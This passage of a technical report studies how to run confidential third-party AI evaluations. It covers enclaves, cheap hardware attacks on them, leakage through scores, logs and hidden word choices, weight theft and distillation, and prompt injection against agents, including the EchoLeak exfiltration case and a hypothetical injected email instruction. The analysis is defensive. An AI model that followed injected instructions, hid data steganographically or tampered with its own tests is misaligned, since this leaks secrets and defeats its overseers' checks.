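Gemini's software includes proprietary functions that are not in any open-source library. Trask and colleagues decided that replacing them would be too much work for this project, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The model server communicated through a connection that links programs on the same machine, which suggests that it did not need a network. But this only describes how Google set up the server, and does not guarantee what the hidden code could do, as the approved list was supposed to.

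The evaluators also could not fully confirm what the measurements represented. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open and outsiders have validated Google's build process, but each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly. Evaluators can therefore compare a measurement with the value Google publishes but cannot derive that value themselves.

Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to break an enclave. That argument is weaker here because Google also owned the model, and the questions were meant to be secret from the company. If Google had wanted to mislead the evaluators, its verification service could have approved the wrong software without any help from Intel or NVIDIA. There is no sign that this happened, and Trask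 and colleagues list the reliance on Google's service as a weakness to address. An evaluator could reduce the problem by checking the chip manufacturers' signatures directly, or by using a cloud that belongs to neither party.

AVERI staff decrypted the model's full outputs and judged them, although the overview of the method shows only aggregate metrics leaving the enclave. People needed to read the answers because no simple program can decide whether free text is harmful. This did not expose the questions to Google, which, according to OpenMined, could not see the responses either. That arrangement is acceptable for a public model with its safeguards on, but with a helpful-only version, a dishonest evaluator could use it to obtain dangerous instructions without the developer noticing.

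The claim of "less than 5% compute overhead" comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, not from the pilot. The paper contains no timings. It also contains no scores, so outsiders cannot compare the results with those of an ordinary test on the same model. Half of its 30 authors are affiliated with Google and the rest belong to the organisations that took part, so the pilot still lacks an independent assessment.

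Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could help in testing models that attack their own tests. They suggest that if a model altered the test software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This seems too optimistic, because a hash taken when software loads does not automatically change if the software changes later. Stopping the machine would require another mechanism to detect the change.

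### Linking a score to the model people use

Even a perfect double-blind test leaves room for a developer to submit one model and sell another. Matching serial numbers would help only if the developer assigned them honestly. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have the enclave compute the model's hash instead. Their protocol has three parts:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the test, an enclave compresses it and signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
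2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor send the encrypted model, test code and questions to an enclave. It runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of all three to one overall result.
3. **Use.** Customers' requests go to another enclave, which loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit result.

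A customer can then confirm that an answer came from the tested model without learning its weights. This requires the developer to serve its customers from enclaves as well. Even a small update changes the hash, so weekly updates would require weekly audits or an agreed rule for minor changes.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. Their set-up could not use a GPU. They tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using 500 prompts each for general knowledge, summarising and toxic content.

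| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Knowledge test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The enclave cost more than twice as much as the same four cores without one, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure appears to describe the processor without an enclave, since its price of $2.61 is roughly 21.7 times the GPU's $0.12. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

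Speed is a bigger constraint than cost. A test with 10,000 queries of 200 tokens each would cost $116 in the enclave, which any evaluator could afford, but it would take more than 12 days, compared with under three hours on the GPU. The accuracy figures also suggest that a score for the compressed model may understate what the full model can do.

GPUs with a protected mode have removed most of this penalty. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. Protection reduced the amount of text the system could produce by 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with standard software, and it slowed training by 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells this kind of protection, but they describe their method in detail and report the unfavourable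 figures too. They used up to eight GPUs together, which Schnabl and colleagues had described a year earlier as unsupported. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not test it.

### Attacks on the hardware

Two groups of researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this protection cheaply by placing a small device, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

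*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on current Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attack exploits deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Someone watching the encrypted traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them without breaking the encryption.

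Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing less than 50 euros to redirect memory requests, giving an attacker access to memory that should be protected. According to KU Leuven, the attack leaves no trace, and data centre maintenance staff or a government with access to the building could carry it out.

These attacks weaken the trust assumption in two ways. Most directly, the operator of a machine may be able to read secrets on it without the manufacturer's help. That contradicts Trask and colleagues, who wrote in 2026 that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. They did not discuss either attack.

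The other consequence affects machines that nobody has tampered with. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel processor's attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports on any computer. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running programs on an unprotected GPU. If an evaluator received a forged report, all three checks would pass, and the evaluator would then send the questions to an ordinary computer whose operator could read them.

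The manufacturers responded that they had never promised protection against physical attacks of this type. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, for the same reason. In its reply to Battering RAM, Intel adds that a feature of some newer processors adds protection against that kind of attack, and that users should understand the physical security of the machines they rely on.

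The replies are consistent with the companies' earlier documents, but they do not help an evaluator worried mainly about the operator. A software update cannot fix the weakness either. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's older enclaves for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. Large models need that capacity, so the older design is not an option. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

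Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that recovered a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors.

The best available remedy is to restrict which machines may receive secrets. The parties can accept attestation only from particular processors they know are in a secure building, so a key stolen from any other machine is useless. Some enclave users adopted this approach or started checking where machines were located after Chuang and colleagues disclosed their findings. The parties must still trust whoever guards the building, which brings back some of the trust that enclaves were supposed to replace.

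The choice of building therefore determines who bears the risk.

| Who houses the machine | What a physical attack by the host would expose |
|---|---|
| Developer | The evaluator's questions |
| Evaluator | The developer's weights |
| Independent cloud company | Both, but the host has less reason to want either |

A developer may still refuse the independent cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites the research organisation RAND's five security levels for model weights. The top two, for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, call for enclaves that protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude the attacks described here from what their enclaves are meant to withstand, so the enclaves do not meet that condition without strong physical security around them.

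As another precaution, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break every system to forge the result. But the secrets would be on every system, and a weakness in any one could reveal them. The precaution therefore suits audits that use public questions and open models, but it is a poor choice for a double-blind test.

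### Cryptographic alternatives

Three families of cryptographic methods could protect an evaluation by relying on mathematics rather than on a chip manufacturer. Each family hides different information.

Secure multi-party computation splits every secret number into random-looking shares. To share a number x between two parties, a program picks a random x₁ and sets x₂ = x − x₁, with all arithmetic wrapping around at a fixed large number. Each party holds one share, which by itself reveals nothing about x. The parties can add two secret numbers by each adding the shares they hold, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. The method would hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, and both would learn only the agreed result.

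This method is hard to scale to large models. If the model in the running example uses all its parameters for every token, it performs about 700 billion multiplications per token. Grouping these multiplications into large matrix operations greatly reduces the number of messages, but other steps in a language model, such as comparing numbers or computing exponentials, also require communication. The basic versions of the method also assume that both parties follow the procedure.

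Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. For example, it can combine the encrypted forms of 2 and 3 to get the encrypted form of 5 without decrypting any of the three numbers. The evaluator would encrypt its questions, the developer would run the model on them without being able to read them, and the evaluator would decrypt the answers. The weights would never leave the developer. But the evaluator could not tell whether the developer had used the right model, and the developer would have to trust the evaluator to report the score truthfully.

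A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer could publish a hash of its weights and later prove that a certain answer came from the model with that hash. This would keep the weights private and prevent the developer from switching models. It would not hide the questions from the developer, who has to read them to run the model and produce the proof.

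| Method | Hides questions from the developer | Hides weights from the evaluator | Shows which model ran | Cost for large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the enclave hashes the weights | 1–3% with tuned software, 30–40% with standard software (Asad and Grunseid) |
| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | Only with extra checks | High, with no settled figure |
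| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | No | Not yet usable at this scale (Pattern Labs and Anthropic) |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | Yes | "Orders of magnitude slower" (Schnabl and colleagues) |

The judgements on homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs date from 2025, and both come from people proposing enclaves. They are also rough, and not based on measurements of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Still, even an enclave that slows a model by 40% is far faster than a method that slows it a thousandfold. For now, cryptographic methods are more realistic for small parts of an evaluation, such as comparing two hashes or adding up scores from several evaluators, than for running the model.

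### The running example in an enclave

The developer and the evaluator could rent a machine with eight of the GPUs that Asad and Grunseid tested. Each GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the 700 gigabytes of weights would fit easily in the total of 1,464 gigabytes. An independent cloud company would house the machine, and both parties would accept attestation only from that machine's processors.

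The developer uploads the weights, and the evaluator uploads the questions and answer key. The approved program runs the test ten times and releases the rounded average score. Both parties approve this release in advance, as their labels require. The enclave deletes the transcript when it shuts down.

Protected GPUs process long questions with one-word answers inefficiently. Asad and Grunseid found some of their highest performance penalties when models read a lot and wrote little. If protection cut the speed by 40%, a one-hour test would take an hour and forty minutes, and the delay would hardly matter to either party.

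The developer would probably want to hide some of the code that runs its model. The evaluator could allow only functions on the approved list, or accept uninspected code, as AVERI did, and disclose this next to the score. These questions are dangerous enough to justify the extra engineering that the approved list requires.

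## Filtering what leaves a protected environment

The approved program in an enclave has to send out at least a score, and any output can carry more than the parties intended. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have a similar problem when they move data from secret networks to less secret ones. Their methods work well for small, fixed-format outputs but much less well for free text.

### One-way links and guards

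Governments call these methods cross-domain technology, where a domain is a network or group of systems under a single security policy. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to work out which data flows they need and reduce the risk in each, rather than expect one appliance between two networks to eliminate it. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* explains that NCSC thinks of the controls as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that build confidence in the data as it moves.

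A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker on the receiving side cannot send commands back because the link has no hardware to carry them. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it often sends extra copies. A diode doesn't inspect what it carries, so an outward link would transmit the model's weights as readily as an evaluation score.

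A guard inspects, alters or blocks data leaving the protected environment. The most thorough guards parse the original file, extract the content that the policy allows and pass on only a new file built from that content. If a tester exports scores in a spreadsheet, the guard copies the permitted numbers into a new file and leaves out hidden sheets, comments and author names. Glasswall, a company that sells such filters, rebuilds files in software and then checks them on a separate chip before transfer.

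A second filter helps if the first has a bug, but only if the two use different code and different supporting libraries, since two copies of one filter would let the same malicious file through. Some exports also need human approval. Logiq, a security consultancy, describes a release process in which staff check the data against set rules, approve it where necessary, send it by an authorised route and keep a record for auditors.

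Import and export should use separate routes, as in the designs in Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024). In an AI evaluation, the weights and questions would enter by one route and the results would leave by another, so a fault in the upload software would not create a way for data to leave.

In the United States, the National Security Agency's Raise the Bar strategy applies to all cross-domain systems that protect US classified information and to all those sold for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The detailed requirements are in the 2021 baseline, version 4.1, dated July 2022, according to CSIAC (2024), a set of slides from a US defence information centre. A private AI evaluation falls outside these rules unless it involves classified material.

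NCSC wrote the British guidance for a wider audience, namely any organisation that expects targeted attacks by capable attackers and would suffer great harm from a breach. That includes evaluators with dangerous biology questions and developers with valuable weights. For new designs, the guidance largely replaces 13 earlier principles, and NCSC is phasing out its older patterns for importing and exporting data. Glasswall and Everfox describe their products in terms of the earlier documents, so a buyer should ask how a product fits the new guidance.

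### What a format check can catch

A guard can list every acceptable score in advance. In the running example, it accepts only a whole number from 0 to 1,000 and then writes that number out itself in one fixed format. Otherwise, a program could write the same score as 620, 0620, 620.0 or 6.2e2, and its choice among the four could hide two bits in each score. Even with this check, the guard cannot verify that 620 is the true result.

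A guard cannot check free text against a list of allowed values. It can confirm that a transcript contains only ordinary characters and stays under a certain length, but a sentence that paraphrases a secret question looks like any other sentence. An attacker can also hide a message in the choice of words, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers two simple filters, both of which a capable attacker can evade. One flags suspicious patterns such as long runs of numbers, and the other flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

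| Output | What a guard can check | What can still leak | Narrower substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Type, range, number of releases | Up to 10 bits each time | Pass or fail |
| Transcript | Length, characters, known passwords | Questions, hazardous answers, hidden messages | Scores for each topic, computed inside |
| Activations | Size, shape, choice of layers | Details of the model, hidden data | The result of an analysis run inside |
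| Logs | Fixed event codes | Secrets in error messages, patterns of events | One status line at the end |

Logs can leak a lot of information through many small entries. Suppose the test program writes one of 16 status codes every minute. Each code can carry four bits, so a malicious program could send out the whole 1,000-bit answer key in 250 minutes, and every line would pass a format check. A single final line reporting only whether the run finished or failed would carry one bit.

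### How repeated scores reveal the answers

An exact score carries at most 9.97 bits, so a developer would need at least 101 runs (1,000/9.97, rounded up) to recover 1,000 unknown yes/no answers from scores alone. If the program releases only pass or fail, the minimum is 1,000 runs.

These are lower limits, and a simple attack takes longer. The developer could submit a program that answers "yes" to everything, then change one answer per run and see whether the score rises or falls. If the scores are exact, this takes about 1,000 runs. The developer would not need to read the questions, because hidden code could count them as they arrive. Shuffling the questions makes the attack harder, but the code could still recognise a question by its text.

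A pass-or-fail result usually reveals much less than one bit per run. If the pass mark is 700, someone who starts by guessing will score near 500, fail almost every time, and learn almost nothing from each failure.

The release rule for the running example allows one score for each model and question set. A developer could get around it by changing a single weight, which technically makes a new model. The evaluator should therefore give the question set a lifetime budget that covers all models. Ten exact scores reveal at most 100 bits of the key, and the evaluator would then replace the questions. However, a developer who tests every weekly version would use up the budget in ten weeks.

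Rounding the score stretches the budget.

| Released result | Possible values | Most bits per run | Fewest runs to recover 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 1,001 | 9.97 | 101 |
| Nearest 10 | 101 | 6.66 | 151 |
| Nearest 50 | 21 | 4.39 | 228 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |

Even coarse rounding only slightly more than doubles the minimum, and it makes the score less useful. Rounding to the nearest 50 turns every result from 675 to 724 into 700, so a reader who sees 700 cannot tell whether the model answered fewer than 700 questions correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes the same trade-off for the confidence values that a model returns with its answers. Rounding them makes the model harder to copy but also makes the values less useful to honest users.

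### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about any single item in a dataset by adding random noise. Let M be the program that releases the noisy score, and let K and K′ be two answer keys that differ in one answer. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of results S:

Pr[M(K) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(K′) ∈ S].

A small ε means the result would have been almost as likely if one answer in the key had been different, so someone who sees the result learns little about that answer. Changing one answer changes the score by at most one, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale 1/ε, which has a standard deviation of √2/ε.

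With ε = 0.1, any result is at most about 10.5% more likely under one key than under the other. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 questions. The average of ten runs already had a random error of about five, so the total error rises to about 15. A score of 620 would still support the developer's claim of fewer than 700, but a score of 680 no longer would.

The protection weakens with each release, because the values of ε add up. Ten releases at 0.1 give a total of 1, which allows a ratio of 2.7 between the two probabilities. A hundred releases give a total of 10 and a ratio of about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. Keeping the total at 1 over a hundred releases would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 141 questions to each score, which would make the test almost worthless. The evaluator therefore still needs a budget.

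This kind of noise protects single answers, but it does not protect the weights or hide facts about the whole test, such as the model's strength in virology. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) identifies another gap for models that return text. Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can tell two similar datasets apart, but a data owner may care more about whether someone can extract a particular passage. The paper therefore measures how many attempts an extraction would take, which is at least 2ᵇ for a passage with protection level b. At b = 20, that is more than a million attempts, far above the running example's limit of 10,000 queries.

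### Limiting the number of bytes

The weights are much larger than anything an evaluator needs to take away, so a cap on outgoing data protects them well. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying out the 700-gigabyte model would take 700 days. At 10 megabytes a day, it would take about 190 years. The cap works however the thief gets in, as long as it covers every route out. *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) describes preliminary controls of this kind on Anthropic's own systems.

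An evaluation can operate under a far lower output cap than a commercial service. Ten runs of 1,000 yes/no answers come to 1,250 bytes. Even if each answer were 500 words long, one run would total only about 3 megabytes.

The times above are too long, because a thief can compress the weights first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per parameter is probably feasible if the thief later retrains the model to repair the damage. The model in the running example would then shrink to 87.5 gigabytes. Stealing it would take 88 days under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, or 24 years under a cap of 10 megabytes a day. The higher cap would let out about a third of the compressed model during a test of 20 business days, so the parties should choose the lower one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM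 Weight Theft* (2026) also recommends limiting uploads to the minimum that legitimate work requires.

A busy commercial service cannot cut its traffic that far, so Rinberg and colleagues propose checking its answers. A language model generates each word partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. A separate trusted server can repeat the computation with the same seed and flag words the model would have been unlikely to produce. For a one-terabyte model whose service sends out about a terabyte of data each day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this check would extend the time needed to steal the model secretly from about one day to more than 200. They tested the detector on models of up to 30 billion parameters, so the estimate for the larger model is an extrapolation.

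*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests another arrangement, in which the most capable model stays inside the protected environment and sends answers of only a few bits to a weaker model outside. The weaker model then writes the full text for the user. This allows a very low cap on how much information leaves the environment, but it doesn't suit users who need the stronger model's own words.

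### Why a byte limit does not stop distillation

Distillation requires only the model's answers, which take up little space. For example, 100,000 answers of 3 kilobytes each total 300 megabytes. At a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, they could all leave in about seven hours. Even at 10 megabytes a day, they would take only 30 days.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are Anthropic's own and concern its rivals. If each exchange was 3 kilobytes, the total would be 48 gigabytes, or 7% of the size of the weights in the running example. A cap on output that looked strict for weights would have done little to prevent copying on that scale.

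To slow distillation, the parties have to limit the number and content of the answers, as the one-word endpoint in the running example does. When a test needs free text, they can only cap the number of queries, which may leave an honest evaluator with too few to repeat a surprising result. For the remaining risk, they have to rely on vetting and a contract that forbids training on the outputs.

### Tests that need the model's internals

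An evaluator who looks for hidden behaviour may need activations, which are too numerous to review by eye. If each layer of a model produces 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, recording one layer over 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each produces about 1.6 gigabytes. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) warns that activations approved for export can carry hidden information out of a compromised system.

It is safer to analyse the activations inside and release only the conclusion. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds an architecture around this idea. It has three components:

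- protected hardware that runs the model
- an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", a standard set of functions that give the evaluator analytical signals without the raw parameters
- a governed exit pipeline, which limits how much anyone could extract through the results

The proposal also describes three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties, to encourage more developers to take part. It rates the protected hardware as ready for production, but the cheap physical attacks of 2025 make that rating hard to accept for an evaluation in which one party houses the machine. The instrumentation layer is still an untested design, and the proposal calls for a pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a broader gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

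Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested part of a similar design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The think tank examined the model with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that records activations, and demonstrated controls on access and exports.

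McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the protection adds 33–38% overhead for GLM-5.1. Their table lists 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and gives 38.3% as the main figure, which appears to come from another model.

| Set-up | Time without protection | Time with protection | Overhead | GLM-5.1 overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Slow mode, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
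| Slow mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Most of the overhead arises because the tool makes the main processor send instructions to the GPU one at a time. Generating one token takes hundreds of instructions, which the software normally records once and replays with a single instruction. The tool has to turn this replay off because it would skip the small pieces of code that copy out activations. The protected mode then delays each instruction because it encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the GPU.

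The percentages leave out the slowdown from slow mode itself. Running in slow mode with the tool took about three and a half times as long as an ordinary unprotected run, and almost five times as long when protection was added. An evaluator should plan for the larger figure. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better tool could use slow mode only for the layers under study, but nobody had built one when they wrote.

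Their post appeared on the website of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform and sells such services. It shows that existing tools work in an enclave at a tolerable speed. It does not measure how much a dishonest evaluator could extract through the exit, which a developer would want to know before allowing the tools to be used on an unreleased model.

### Sending code to private data

An evaluator can also use reviewed code to answer questions about training data it isn't allowed to read. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration with EleutherAI, an AI research group. EleutherAI hosted a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents, some of which came from the UK institute and contained a lot of biological information. The evaluator wanted to know whether the dataset included material on three fairly harmless agents, which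 stood in for dangerous ones.

The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real documents, then wrote and tested a search program. EleutherAI reviewed the program before running it on the real data. The program ranked documents higher if they used the search terms often, with extra weight for terms that were rare in the dataset. It flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and released only a summary.

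Precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found.

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The partners could calculate recall because they already knew which documents were relevant. In a real test, the evaluator would see how many documents the search had flagged, but not how many it had missed. EleutherAI and OpenMined therefore advise evaluators to measure their method on other data first. They also suggest that the owner could release a few sample documents to help the evaluator understand the errors. This would reduce privacy but make the result more reliable.

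The arrangement protects the data owner better than the evaluator. Code review reveals the search terms to the developer, who could remove the matching documents before running the search. The evaluator also had no proof that the program had run on the promised data, and OpenMined listed such proof as future work. An enclave with attestation could prove what ran, though the parties would still have to establish that the dataset was the one used in training.

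### Redaction and human review

Automated redaction removes sensitive passages before release. It works best on secrets with a recognisable form, such as access keys that begin with a fixed prefix, but hazardous knowledge has no fixed form. If a redaction filter performed like the keyword search in the EleutherAI project, it would miss 21% to 43% of the passages it should remove. If it were as precise as the keyword "RSV", about eight of every nine passages it removed would be harmless. That search was deliberately simple, and better methods should make fewer errors, but making any filter stricter will usually delete more harmless text along with the dangerous text.

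Adding a second filter helps less when the filters check meaning than when they check file formats. If each misses 20% of dangerous passages and their errors are unrelated, only 4% get past both. In practice the figure will probably be higher, because an unusual paraphrase is likely to get past both filters. Redacting too much is also a problem, because a reader cannot reproduce an attack, or judge how serious it is, from a transcript without the wording that made it work.

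A human reviewer can judge what an answer means, but reading is slow. A thousand answers of 500 words would take one person about 33 hours at 250 words a minute. Reading a sample saves time but can miss rare problems. If ten of the 1,000 answers are dangerous, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. A reviewer also cannot be expected to notice a message hidden in ordinary word choices.

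The reviewer would also see both the questions and the model's answers, which nobody may do under the labels in the running example. If the evaluator's staff read the answers, as AVERI's did in the Gemini pilot, the developer of a helpful-only model would want its own check on what left the enclave, and that check would expose the questions. The parties in the running example avoid this problem because a program can score yes/no answers.

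The red team's transcripts are easier to handle because the developer may read them in full. They need redaction only when a copy goes to someone else, and a person who understands the attack should decide which details that recipient needs.

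## Enforcing the rules when an AI agent handles the information

A developer that receives many red-team transcripts may use an AI agent to sort them. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a file reader or an email account. Using an agent makes the rules described so far harder to enforce. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and, as Fokou notes, has no reliable way to tell them apart. It also produces each reply from a single context, which is all the text it takes into account, so a secret from one file can end up in a reply about another. An agent with an email tool can send that reply before anyone has read it.

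### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

Prompt injection places instructions in a model's input to make the model do something its operator did not intend. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in material that the model retrieves, such as a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails for a manager. If one of those emails contains an instruction to forward a private message to a stranger, the agent may do it.

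*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. An outsider only had to send the employee a crafted email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, hidden instructions in the email could make the answer send confidential data to the attacker, even if the employee clicked on nothing. The attack got past Microsoft's injection detector and its filters on Copilot's output.

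The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, a month before the details became public, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a commercial AI product, though the only people known to have done this with EchoLeak are the researchers who found it.

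Better detectors would reduce the risk but not remove it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks defeated one combination of trained defences in every attempt and 12 other defences with similar ease. To protect a secret from a determined attacker, an operator needs a rule that still holds after the attacker has fooled the model.

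### Labels and a check outside the model

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the label rules of the 1970s to agents. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a list of permitted readers. The join of several labels is untrusted if any of them is, and it keeps only the readers they all permit. The system works as follows:

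1. A tool fetches data and attaches a label. For an email, the permitted readers might be its sender and recipients.
2. The program running the agent adds the data to the context and updates the context's label.
3. The model proposes a tool call. The program gives the proposal the label of the whole context, because it cannot tell which parts influenced the model.
4. Before the call runs, a separate check compares its labels with the rule for that tool. The model can neither change the labels nor skip the check.
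5. If the call passes, it runs and its result gets a label too. If it fails, the program blocks it or asks a person.

Costa and colleagues use two main rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the context is trusted. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only to its permitted readers. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if doing so satisfies either rule, since a request made in a trusted context probably reflects what the user wants. For secrets about an unreleased model, requiring both is safer, because an agent can misunderstand even an honest instruction.

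The check also has to cover every route by which data can leave. By default, FIDES checks tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, but in EchoLeak the reply itself could carry the data out. Costa and colleagues say the same check can cover replies where necessary. An operator should apply it to replies if the software that displays them can contact outside servers.

FIDES prevents an agent from copying secret text to the wrong reader, but the agent's choices can still reveal secrets. If an agent answers reports faster when they affect an unreleased model, a red team could work out that the model exists. Preventing this would require noninterference, under which an agent that had read a secret could hardly use any tool whose effects outsiders can see. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive.

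### A triage agent with a secret

In the running example, the red team's report on its attack goes to the developer's triage agent. Staff ask the agent to set the report's priority, summarize it for the safeguards team and email the red team to confirm receipt. To set the priority, the agent consults the unreleased model's release schedule, which only the safeguards team may read.

The report quotes the attack in full. Because the attack makes models ignore their rules, it may also work on the triage agent. Suppose the quoted text also tells the model to email any confidential information to an outside address. The labels would change as follows.

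| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assign the task | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
| Agent loads the release schedule | Trusted; safeguards team | Trusted; safeguards team |
| Agent reads the report | Untrusted; safeguards team and red team | Untrusted; safeguards team |

The agent now proposes three emails, and the developer requires each to satisfy both rules.

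| Proposed email | Is the context trusted? | May the recipient read it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date to the outside address | No | No | Blocked |
| Confirmation to the red team | No | No | Blocked |
| Summary to the safeguards team | No | Yes | Blocked |

The check keeps the release date secret without having to recognise the attack. But it also blocks the confirmation and the summary, which staff had asked for. Even if the confirmation contains only the words "report received", it gets the label of everything the agent has read, a problem called over-labelling.

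### Separate contexts and narrow answers

The simplest remedy is to keep the schedule and the report in separate contexts. One agent handles the report and never sees the schedule, so it cannot leak the release date. A second agent has the schedule and sets the priority, but receives only a short form describing the flaw.

Splitting the work among agents helps only if the messages between them keep their labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how a prompt injection planted in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to other agents. If the red team uses an agent to send its reports, the developer should treat everything from that agent as untrusted, whatever label the red team gave it.

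The triage agent still has to act on a report that it should not read. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, and FIDES both solve this by splitting the agent into two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, while a planning model with the tools receives only a placeholder, such as "report_1". The planning model can use the email tool to send report_1 to the safeguards team without reading it. Its context remains trusted, and the rule for that tool can allow untrusted content as long as the agent chose the recipient in a trusted context.

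According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can open a placeholder and read the contents, but doing so makes the context untrusted, and the rules then block many later actions.

FIDES also allows narrow extraction, in which the quarantined model must answer in a fixed format. A triage form could have four levels of severity, eight affected components and a yes/no field for whether other companies' models are vulnerable. That gives 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 possible answers, or six bits, which is too few to carry a hidden instruction to the planning model. FIDES records the format in the label, so a rule can allow such an answer from an untrusted source but block free text.

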